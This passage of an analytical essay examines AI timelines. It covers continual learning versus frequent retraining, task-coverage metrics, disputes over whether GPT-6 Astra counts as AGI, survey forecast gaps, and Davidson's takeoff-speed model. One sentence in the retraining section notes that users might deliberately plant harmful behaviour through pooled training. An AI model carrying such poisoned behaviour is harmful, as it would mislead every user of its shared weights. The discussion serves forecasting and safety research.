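| 10 | 100% | 86% | 99% |

The original list can't be used to tell the two systems apart. The earlier comparison of the broad slow learner and the narrow fast learner had the same limitation, because both reached 100 percent when given three years to learn. If work changes as assumed here, the slow learner never gets above about 86 percent, while the fast one stays near 99.

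The results depend heavily on the assumption that 5 percent of task value turns over each year. With a three-year lag, coverage settles at 94 percent if turnover is 2 percent, and at 73 percent if it is 10 percent. If the system can already do half of the new work, coverage settles at about 93 percent with 5 percent turnover. Many changes at work are also minor. For example, a model can probably handle a revised tax form by reading the instructions. Only work that takes a system a long time to learn belongs in the 5 percent, so that figure may be too high for ordinary times. But AI may change jobs faster than they have changed before.

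The 14 percent that the slow system can't do may be spread across the economy or concentrated in a few places. If every job includes some new tasks, employers will need to keep someone in each job or combine the leftover parts of several jobs into one. If the new tasks mostly belong to new occupations, the system may take over the old ones completely. In both cases, an evaluator would report a full substitute for human labour when using the original task list, but not when using a current one.

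### Retraining in place of continual learning

Only the lag before the system gains new skills matters in this calculation, so fast retraining by its developer works as well as learning during use. This is the best reply to the continual-learning argument.

A commenter who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to Patel's June 2025 essay. The commenter expected developers to fine-tune models every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work. The commenter thought this solution would be crude at first and that better ones would follow. Patel gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032, while the commenter gave even odds by the end of 2028, mainly because the commenter expected AI to speed up the research.

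Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning could resemble human learning more than Patel allows. People at work adjust when they notice, or a colleague tells them, that something went well or badly. Developers could likewise train a model on other people's feedback and its own assessment of the outcome. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. Developers can also make up for inefficient learning by using more computing power, building practice environments and sharing what one model learns with every copy.

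In 2026 a reader asked Byrnes to suppose that a million copies of a future Claude model, Opus 9, each work for a week, and that a month later Anthropic uses their experience to train Opus 10. Together, the copies would have done about 19,000 years of work. The reader pointed out that human knowledge has also grown over the centuries because each generation teaches the next, not because anyone keeps learning for that long. If every new skill arrived within a month or two, coverage in the example above would stay at 99 percent or higher.

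Patel has partly moved towards this view. In June 2025 he found it hard to see how models could learn on the job within the next few years, and that December he thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. By June 2026 he was describing how such learning might work at the end of 2027. An AI system would work alongside someone for a week, and if the person gave it a thumbs up, training would transfer what it had learned to the base model.

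One method for the transfer is on-policy self-distillation, which uses two versions of the same model, a teacher with the full record of the week's session and a student without it. As the student attempts a real task, training compares its prediction of each next fragment of text with the teacher's and adjusts the student's weights to bring the predictions closer together. If this works, the student behaves as though it had the record. The method needs no automatic check on the finished work, and it provides information at every fragment, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may provide a single score at the end.

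Others had been more hopeful for some time. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research has brought lasting weight changes closer than people commonly assume. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts Patel's original position with that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was publicly more optimistic in August 2025.

Retraining works best for knowledge that many customers share. A new accounting standard affects thousands of firms at once, so the copies working for them would soon have plenty of examples, but the biologist's slides come from only one laboratory. Patel cites the model that suggests edits in the programming tool Cursor. The model keeps learning from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns the same thing from all of them, namely which edits programmers accept. As of June 2026, he had seen no product whose model learned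 different things for different users, because one user's sessions contain too little data for current training methods.

Separate weights for each customer would also cost more to run. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when more than 2,400 requests run on the same weights at once. A large company could keep its own version that busy, but serving an individual might take over a hundred times as much computing power per request. This problem largely disappears if a small set of extra weights can hold what the model learned about each customer.

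### Could retraining make mistakes permanent?

Byrnes replied that it hardly matters whether Opus 9 trains a successor or trains itself, since both are ways of getting continual learning to work in language models. He doubts that either would succeed for long. Training a model on everything it writes adds no knowledge. Another reader pointed out that at best it changes nothing, because a model already predicts its own output as well as anything can. If the training text favours the model's most likely words, repeated rounds will make its responses less and less varied.

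A developer would therefore have to train on something better than the model's ordinary output. The model might think about a question for a long time, and the developer would then train it only on the conclusion. Byrnes thinks this might work a little. But some conclusions would be wrong, and after training on them the model would hold them confidently and make further mistakes because of them. Byrnes expects the model to get worse over many rounds.

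The first reader answered that this danger comes from training on text that nobody has checked against the world. Agents doing real work can run experiments, collect new data and have people review their results. The developer could then train on the reviewed work and leave out the working notes. In the reader's analogy, a schoolchild would learn little from the notebooks of a million graduate students but could learn a great deal from textbooks based on their papers.

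The reader is probably right where mistakes show up quickly. A developer can exclude a faulty program from training when it fails its tests, but a faulty rule for pricing insurance may look successful for years, and by then many rounds of training may have relied on it. Self-distillation seems especially vulnerable because it treats the teacher's conclusions as correct, and a thumbs up at the end of the week does little to check them. Pooled training could also spread a model's mistake to all its copies, whereas an employee who learns a wrong lesson doesn't automatically pass it on to every other employee. Patel adds that users might plant harmful behaviour on purpose.

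A second danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm for networks that keep learning. If so, developers could retrain models often without erasing their old skills, and broadly skilled systems that learn poorly might be temporary. But a fix for forgetting would also preserve anything a model had learned wrongly.

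The retraining reply is therefore strong for skills that many workplaces share and that someone can check soon after use, but much weaker for knowledge that matters to only one employer or that takes years to prove right or wrong. No existing task list divides the economy this way, so the size of each part is unknown.

### Novelty and the proofs of 2026

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* also found no example of a correct and novel idea from a language model in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field, even though the models had by then produced trillions of words. It put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below one in a thousand.

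Results from the following year contradicted the claim about ideas. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used in 2025 as an example of a problem that may have a simple solution nobody has found. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved during the previous six months' wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the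 300 most-discussed problems, so AI was not mainly finding exceptions to other people's conjectures.

A system with poor continual learning can have important new ideas. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, which adds up to a century of continuous work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished research, while OpenAI denies having seen it. Whoever deserves the credit, the agents presumably had to share what they learned as text, and that was enough for an extremely hard problem, which weakens the saxophone comparison.

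Mathematics is unusually well suited to this because nearly everything a mathematician needs to know about a problem can be written down, and a computer can check the proof. Byrnes's considered objection to language models is also about more than novelty. He imagines millions of them in a sealed box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. People in a similar position invented language, science and a global economy. He doubts that the models would, because each new concept would have to build on earlier ones that existed only in their contexts, not in their weights. A proof of a known conjecture doesn't test this, because it starts from concepts the training supplied. The new construction shows that AI can add one layer of ideas to what people already know, but it doesn't show whether AI could add twenty layers, each building on the last.

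He also gives smaller examples. If he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he expects he would use it better than Claude Code. Someone who packs groceries every day develops a feel for how items fit together.

Patel wrote in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. This is one employer's opinion, and video is a difficult medium for language models. Still, editing his podcast takes far less originality than solving those problems and much more familiarity with one person's preferences, so the continual-learning argument would predict a weakness there.

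### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, reports that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and have been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

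If the doubling continued, the time horizon would reach 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, around the middle of 2028. That would not show that AI could replace any employee with six months' experience, because the horizon measures how long a task takes, not how long a person may have needed to prepare for it. A newcomer with the right skills can complete a 1,000-hour programming project if the instructions are thorough, but a two-hour job in an accounts department, such as working out why an old client's invoices never match, may need someone who has worked there for months.

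Horizons also vary enormously with the type of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 horizons would reach years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A working year is more than 70 times as long as 27 hours. METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the podcaster Robert Wiblin lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure that gap are odd experiments, such as a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

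Long tasks do require some learning. An agent that works through 27 hours' worth of programming has to remember which approaches failed and adapt to what it finds in the code. Patel describes a hope that this kind of learning will eventually be enough. If new employees need six months to become productive, perhaps a model could keep all six months of experience in its context, with no change to its weights.

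That would take a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, stores about 320 kilobytes for each fragment of text in its context, and an hour of video takes up as much context as about a million fragments. One hour of video per working day for six months would fill roughly 40 terabytes. Newer designs store less, and a model could discard most of its input. Amodei told Patel that models may also perform worse on contexts longer than those they trained on. Patel thinks this suggests that skill at short tasks may not carry over fully to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into the remark.

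### Transformative without replacing everyone

A system that can never do the newest 14 percent of work is not a full substitute for people, but it could still change the world greatly. By Davidson's arithmetic, 86 percent of cognitive work would be worth about $43 trillion a year. The actual gain would be smaller wherever the tasks the system can't do limit the value of those it can. Schulman says this already happens in research and engineering, where a model can write far more code than a person without making the person using it a hundred times as productive.

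Karnofsky's original definition of transformative AI doesn't require AI to be able to replace every worker, so AI that did most of the work in science might meet it while still editing video poorly. Patel himself now expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI can become very good at AI research before it gains the other abilities it lacks.

Even without such a breakthrough, the economy in the example would be very different from today's. People would do each new kind of work for its first three years, then hand it over to AI and move on to something newer.

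## How far do such errors move the forecast dates?

Forecasts of AI that can do all or nearly all human work range from 2027 to 2116. Some of this spread arises because the definitions describe different events, and some because forecasters extend a trend, such as the growth of task coverage, that may not determine when the event occurs. Observers may also disagree about whether a strong system, once it exists, meets the definition, which leaves no agreed date to compare with the forecast. A clearer definition would not correct a bad extrapolation, so it helps to estimate these effects separately.

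### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey that produced the dates of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The survey went to about 18,500 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied. Each participant received a random selection of questions, so 1,714 gave dates for the task milestone and 774 for the occupation milestone.

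Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The two dates are the years when the averaged curves reach 50 percent. Neither is the middle answer among the respondents, though people often call them medians. The forecasts are also old by now, since the survey took place a year before the first models that reason before answering.

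The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks. If anything, the question about occupations seems easier to satisfy, since it requires only that machines "could be built" for each one. Both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the extra 69 years should not include time for employers to start using the machines.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured a very hard case may well give a later date. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have had adoption in mind despite the instruction, or may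 have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. This last explanation looks weak, because respondents most often named computing and mathematics occupations as among the last to go.

The question format also made a large difference. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of success, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. Both groups saw the same definition of the milestone about tasks, but the first group put a 50 percent chance of reaching it 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away.

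The last fixed year was usually 2073, 50 years ahead. Any later date for those respondents comes from the shape of the fitted curve, so 2116 partly reflects the statistical method. The two milestones are much closer together at the 10 percent level, which the averaged curves reach in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

The gap also appeared before 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers that put full automation of labour 122 years away.

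| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The way the survey asked its questions probably explains most of the gap, since few AI researchers are likely to expect seven decades between machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job. But the gap doesn't show that respondents overlooked learning ability, because neither question mentioned it and none of the suggested explanations depends on it.

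Definitions also don't explain why the forecast date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Even a clear milestone can get a very inaccurate date. The 2023 respondents expected it would be 27 years before AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years later.

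### More recent forecasts

In an April and May 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert dated AGI to 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, to 2047. The AI Futures Project's dates are far earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

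| Forecast | What must exist | What the date assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey, tasks | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey, occupations | The ability to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply | Nothing stated | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | A commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
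| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026, SAR | AI researchers that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026, TED-AI | AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

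The researchers in 2023 and the superforecasters both gave the date 2047, but for different events. The researchers were forecasting when machines could do everything, including physical work. The superforecasters were forecasting when a system could do most office work, and their date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it did, a 50 percent chance that it would do so by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Someone with exactly these views would put the overall chance at 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 percent by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). That chance would reach 50 percent around 2057 or 2058, about seven years later than the published median of 2050, which assumes that the panel agrees before 2100.

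Definitions can't account for most of the difference between the forecast dates of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. TED-AI has to beat top experts, while the panel's AGI only has to beat very good professionals on most of their tasks. TED-AI should therefore arrive later, but the AI Futures Project forecasts it much earlier. The panel's date includes time for a commercial release and for most panellists to be convinced, and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. These differences might add several years to the gap, but hardly twenty.

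The two groups mainly seem to disagree about how fast AI is improving. They also made their forecasts about six months apart, while the evidence was changing quickly. The panel's median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

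People who use the same definition disagree too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives SAR somewhat less than an even chance of arriving in 2027. The AI Futures Project has also changed its own dates considerably. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of programming three to five years later than its previous model had. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

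Some people who compare forecasts try to remove the differences in definition. FutureSearch does this by asking when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but admits that this definition doesn't quite fit some of the forecasts it includes. Mowshowitz prefers to keep the events separate, because some people forecast a capability, while others forecast an effect on the physical world or the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

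### Extending the wrong trend

A forecaster can define a milestone well and still get its date wrong by extending the wrong trend. Suppose that at the start of 2027 the best AI system is a broad slow learner that can do 80 percent of tasks by value. It gains five percentage points a year, so its trend reaches 100 percent at the start of 2031. At the start of 2029 another developer finishes a narrow fast learner. It can do almost nothing at first, but within three months it has learned all the tasks.

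| Definition | Date on which AI meets it | Forecast from the trend | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% current coverage | Start of 2027 | Start of 2027 | None |
| 100% current coverage | April 2029 | Start of 2031 | 21 months too late |
| 100% coverage within a one-year window | Start of 2029 | Start of 2031 | 24 months too late |

The forecast in the last row could be a year earlier if the broad slow learner's next five percentage points also counted as training and setup. The trend would then meet the definition at the start of 2030, when the system had 95 percent coverage and could learn the rest within the year. The forecast would still be 12 months too late.

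In this example, choosing between current coverage and a one-year window shifts the date by only three months, while failing to foresee the fast learner shifts it by 21. The choice of definition matters more if the fast learner takes longer. If it needed 18 months to learn everything, it would finish in mid-2030, and the trend forecast for current coverage would be only six months late. But it would meet a definition with an 18-month window at the start of 2029, a year and a half before it met one based on current coverage.

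The result also depends on how quickly the broad slow learner improves. If it gains g points a year, its trend reaches 100 percent after 20/g years. The fast learner finishes after 2.25 years, so the trend forecast is too late by

20/g − 2.25 years

whenever this is positive. With a gain of two points a year, the forecast is 7.75 years too late. With a gain of ten points, the broad slow learner finishes first and the trend forecast is correct. The fast learner therefore causes the largest error when existing systems are improving slowly, which is also when a forecaster looking only at them would feel safest in giving a distant date.

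Measuring coverage more carefully would not reveal the fast learner before it exists, so a forecaster has to estimate separately how likely someone is to build one. A median date can hide that estimate. For example, a forecaster might give the fast learner a 30 percent chance of arriving at the start of 2029, and otherwise expect the trend to reach 100 percent coverage at the start of 2031. The median date for 100 percent coverage would still be the start of 2031, the same as if the forecaster had never considered a fast learner.

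Trends can also give dates that are too early. Suppose no fast learner appears and the broad slow learner's annual gain falls from five points to two once it reaches 90 percent, because the remaining tasks are harder to practise. It would then not cover every task until the start of 2034, three years later than the original trend implied.

### When the errors cancel

Treating broad coverage as the ability to do everything makes the date too early. In the example, someone who used the 80 percent threshold to date AI that can do all human work would be 27 months early. The date will be too late if the forecaster overlooks an AI that learns quickly, either by failing to foresee it or by using a definition that counts only what it can already do.

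A forecaster who makes both mistakes may get the date right. The errors cancel when the lower threshold moves the predicted date earlier by the same amount of time that the fast learner finishes ahead of the trend. In the example, the fast learner finishes 1.75 years ahead of the trend, and the broad slow learner would gain 8.75 points in that time. A forecaster who set the threshold at 91.25 percent coverage would therefore predict April 2029, the month in which the fast learner finishes.

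The forecast date would be correct only by luck. If the fast learner came a year later, the same forecast would be a year too early, and if it never came, the forecast would be 21 months too early. Even with the correct date, the forecaster would be expecting the wrong kind of system, one that still couldn't do almost 9 percent of the work and needed a year to learn each additional five percentage points.

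Averaging many forecasts can also cancel out errors, if some forecasters are too impressed by existing skills and others overlook how quickly a new system could learn. But there is no particular reason to expect the two groups to be equally large or equally wrong, and readers can't tell from the average alone whether they are.

### Which trend to extend

Forecasters rarely rely on a single count of tasks. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used three trends to estimate the arrival date of an automated coder (AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers). *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* lists the trends as METR's time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes programmers.

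The forecasters trusted uplift most because they had a clearer idea of the level of uplift at which AI could replace programmers. They weren't sure that any finite time horizon would be enough. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

Kokotajlo estimated, for example, that AI made programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the amount of uplift above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the date would be around November 2027.

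Kokotajlo was struck that all three trends gave nearly the same result. Their agreement is some reassurance about the measurements, but all three measure what current systems contribute. A fast-learning system built on a new approach wouldn't show up in any of them until someone put it to work.

The forecasts did turn out to be too late, but for a different reason. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI's help with research. Their model already allowed AI to speed up research, but in August even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. Late forecasts are therefore not evidence that a narrow fast learner has appeared, since more familiar systems can also arrive earlier than predicted.

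The new methods still give dates for SAR that differ by more than a year, from February 2027 to mid-2028. The milestone is the same in each case, so the range comes entirely from the choice of trend and the assumptions about it.

### Did GPT-6 Astra begin an "AGI era"?

Observers can disagree about when AGI arrived even after the system has been released. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company was not officially calling the model AGI.

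Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connects the claim with OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as doing most economically valuable work better than people. Brockman was less specific. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the briefing in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which is too vague to test. Testing the charter's definition would require an estimate of the share of valuable work that Astra does better than people, and its benchmark scores don't provide one.

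ARC Prize defined AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation declined to call Astra AGI, even though Astra had just beaten the human baseline on nearly all of the foundation's game levels. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so success on them doesn't show that a system can cope with the open-ended problems people face. The foundation also expects AGI to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra had not done. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

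The foundation had not raised its standard in response to Astra. Before the launch, Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* quoted Lukas Donkers, one of the games' designers, as saying that a perfect score wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, although an unsolved test would mean it hadn't. By that standard, Astra removed a reason to deny that AGI exists but didn't prove that it does.

OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation praising how efficiently Astra learns to handle unfamiliar environments. This is evidence of learning ability, but OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at work. The foundation, whose definition concerns learning, thought the same results were not enough to qualify as AGI.

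In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also says the result is impressive but no proof of AGI. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, describes the kind of problem he may have in mind. An AI-run shop in San Francisco fell behind on its rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Astra was a week old when the article appeared, so earlier models must have caused most of that loss.

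Others applied standards that have little to do with current task coverage. Musser interviewed several of them later that month for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived when models mastered language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He and Peter Norvig had already announced its arrival in 2023. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel found that Astra did only things he could do himself, but faster, and thinks it still lacks a creative spark.

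These observers were mostly looking at the same models, but they would date AGI to 2023 or earlier, to September 2026, or to some time in the future. If Astra turns out to be a broad but slow learner, Brockman might be counting it as AGI too soon. Bach's standard could date AGI too late, since a system could transform the economy while learning from far more data than any person reads. It isn't clear that either is wrong by his own definition.

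Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, because one requires generality and the other requires efficient learning. So Huxiu seems wrong to argue that a system that had crossed the threshold would end the dispute, and that the disagreement therefore shows AGI has not arrived.

Disagreement of this kind can also delay the date in a formal forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's question, AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half of the panel agrees that it has. The question's detailed definition should prevent some of the confusion over Astra, but panellists would still have to judge whether a system beats very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If a system met the definition in 2030 but most of the panel did not agree until 2033, a forecaster who had predicted 2030 would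 be three years out.

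## How do these errors change estimates of takeoff speed?

The length of takeoff is the time between two dates, so an error that moves both dates equally doesn't change it. An evaluator who recognises both 20%-AI and 100%-AI two years late still gets the length right. But misclassifying a system usually moves one date more than the other, which makes the estimated length wrong by the difference. Davidson's 2023 model illustrates this well because it converts task coverage into a number of years one step at a time.

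### From training requirements to years

The model starts with the amount of computation that would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knows this figure, but Davidson's median guess in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* is 10³⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). He then guesses that 20%-AI would probably need 10,000 times less effective compute than AGI, or about 10³², though he considers any gap from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

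The model then interpolates between the two. With even spacing on a logarithmic scale, for example, every tenfold increase in effective compute would add 20 percentage points of coverage, so AI could do 40 percent of tasks at 10³³, 60 percent at 10³⁴, 80 percent at 10³⁵ and all of them at 10³⁶.

How fast developers cross the gap depends on the product of three quantities: the efficiency of their algorithms, the computation a dollar buys, and the dollars they spend on the largest training run. In 2023, algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly once a year and computation per dollar about every 2.5 years, which together make effective compute grow about 2.6-fold a year. If spending on the largest run also nearly doubles each year, effective compute grows fivefold a year.

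AI then starts to speed up its own development. Davidson guessed that by the time of 20%-AI, AI would have automated at least 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which would make research about 1.3 times as fast. A more aggressive guess was 40 percent, which would make it about 1.8 times as fast. Faster research produces better AI, which automates more of the research. This loop is held back because each new idea takes more work to find than the last, and because people still have to do the tasks AI can't yet do.

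A rough calculation shows how much the loop can shorten takeoff. Davidson's simplest estimate was that crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take eight years without any help from AI, or two years for each tenfold step. Suppose research runs 1.3 times as fast during the first step, 1.8 times as fast during the second and, to pick two more numbers, three and six times as fast during the last two. The steps then take about 18, 13, 8 and 4 months, so the total falls from eight years to less than four. This exaggerates the effect somewhat because it treats all growth as the result of research, when some comes from spending more money on chips.

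Davidson's full model also includes delays in expanding research and chip production, which lengthen the eight years to about twelve. Automation then cuts the twelve to about five. The three-year median comes from running the model many times with different inputs. The typical gap in those runs was only about 2,000-fold, and in some of them AI research was easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

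Davidson adjusted the results by hand for things the model leaves out, such as sudden breakthroughs and delays in using new systems. The table gives the resulting probabilities, all conditional on AGI arriving by 2100.

| Takeoff shorter than | All cognitive work | AI research only | All cognitive work, if AGI needs only about 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
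| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The middle column measures the time from AI that can automate 20 percent of AI research to AI that can automate all of it. That interval is longer because it begins earlier, when AI is weaker and progress is slower. Davidson called these numbers "not robust". They date from when he doubted that AI could readily automate even 1 percent of cognitive tasks and thought AGI was unlikely by 2030.

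### How much the gap matters

If growth is steady, the length of takeoff is

log₁₀(gap) ÷ log₁₀(annual growth in effective compute)

Davidson expected growth of more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold.

| Gap between 20%-AI and AGI | Fivefold growth a year | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 2 years | 1 year |
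| 10,000-fold | 5.7 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 100-million-fold | 11.4 years | 8 years | 4 years |

Someone who puts the gap at 10,000-fold when it is 100-fold will overestimate the length of takeoff by two years if growth is tenfold a year, and by almost three if it is fivefold. This mistake is easy to make because the size of the gap depends on what AI is good at when it reaches 20 percent.

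### What each kind of system does to the interval

Suppose existing AI still covers less than 20 percent of tasks when someone builds the narrow fast learner that needs three months for each new task. With a one-year window, the learner covers 100 percent of tasks as soon as it exists, so AI passes both of Davidson's markers on the same day and takeoff takes no time. If we count only current coverage and the learner trains on every task at once, AI passes 20 percent during the three months of training and reaches 100 percent by the end, so takeoff lasts less than three months. In both cases there is no gap in effective compute between the markers, because one system meets both.

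The broad slow learner lengthens the interval between 20 and 100 percent coverage. In the earlier example, it reached 80 percent at the start of 2027 and then gained five points a year. If it had passed 20 percent at the start of 2025, its takeoff would last six years, including four for the last 20 points. If it gained only two points a year from the start of 2027, takeoff would last twelve years.

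The two systems can also appear one after the other. If another developer finishes the narrow fast learner at the start of 2029, takeoff begins with the first system and ends with the second.

| Which systems appear | Takeoff by current coverage | Takeoff with a one-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fast learner only | Under 3 months | None |
| Broad slow learner only | 6 years | 6 years |
| Broad slow learner, then narrow fast learner in 2029 | 4 years 3 months | 4 years |

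The table assumes that the slow learner's yearly gains come from new models, so a one-year window doesn't bring them forward.

In the last row, takeoff lasts about four years, but its pace is uneven. Coverage takes two years to rise from 80 to 90 percent, then three months to go from 90 to 100 percent. Anyone whose job is in the last tenth of the economy would see very little happen for years and then lose their advantage within three months, so the average pace would be a poor guide to how much warning they had.

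### Comparative advantage and sudden jumps

Davidson described the possibility of a broad slow learner, though not by that name. He put the chance of a takeoff longer than five years at about 40 percent, mainly because AI may have a strong comparative advantage at some tasks. It does better at tasks that resemble its pre-training, have plentiful data, benefit from memorising a lot of information, or have answers that are easier to check than to find. These advantages might let AI automate 20 percent of tasks long before it could do the rest.

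The case for a small gap rests partly on a comparison with chimpanzees, which perhaps couldn't do 20 percent of human tasks even with the best possible preparation. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training a neural network three times as large, on proportionally more data, takes roughly ten times as much computation, so a tenfold gap might be enough. But as Davidson acknowledges, both the comparison and the model put all intelligence on a single scale, which tends to make the model predict a faster takeoff.

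The comparison with chimpanzees also involves learning, because people are set apart by how much they can learn from others. A person raised by chimpanzees would have few human skills. Evidence about brains may therefore be a fair guide to the gap for a system that learns as people do, but a poor guide for one that reached 20 percent by training on nearly everything people have written.

The model is also limited because it treats algorithms and computation as the inputs to progress and leaves out data and practice environments. A broad slow learner stalls mostly because developers can't supply realistic practice for the remaining tasks. The model can represent this only as a larger gap, which more computation would eventually close, but more computation doesn't produce records that nobody has kept.

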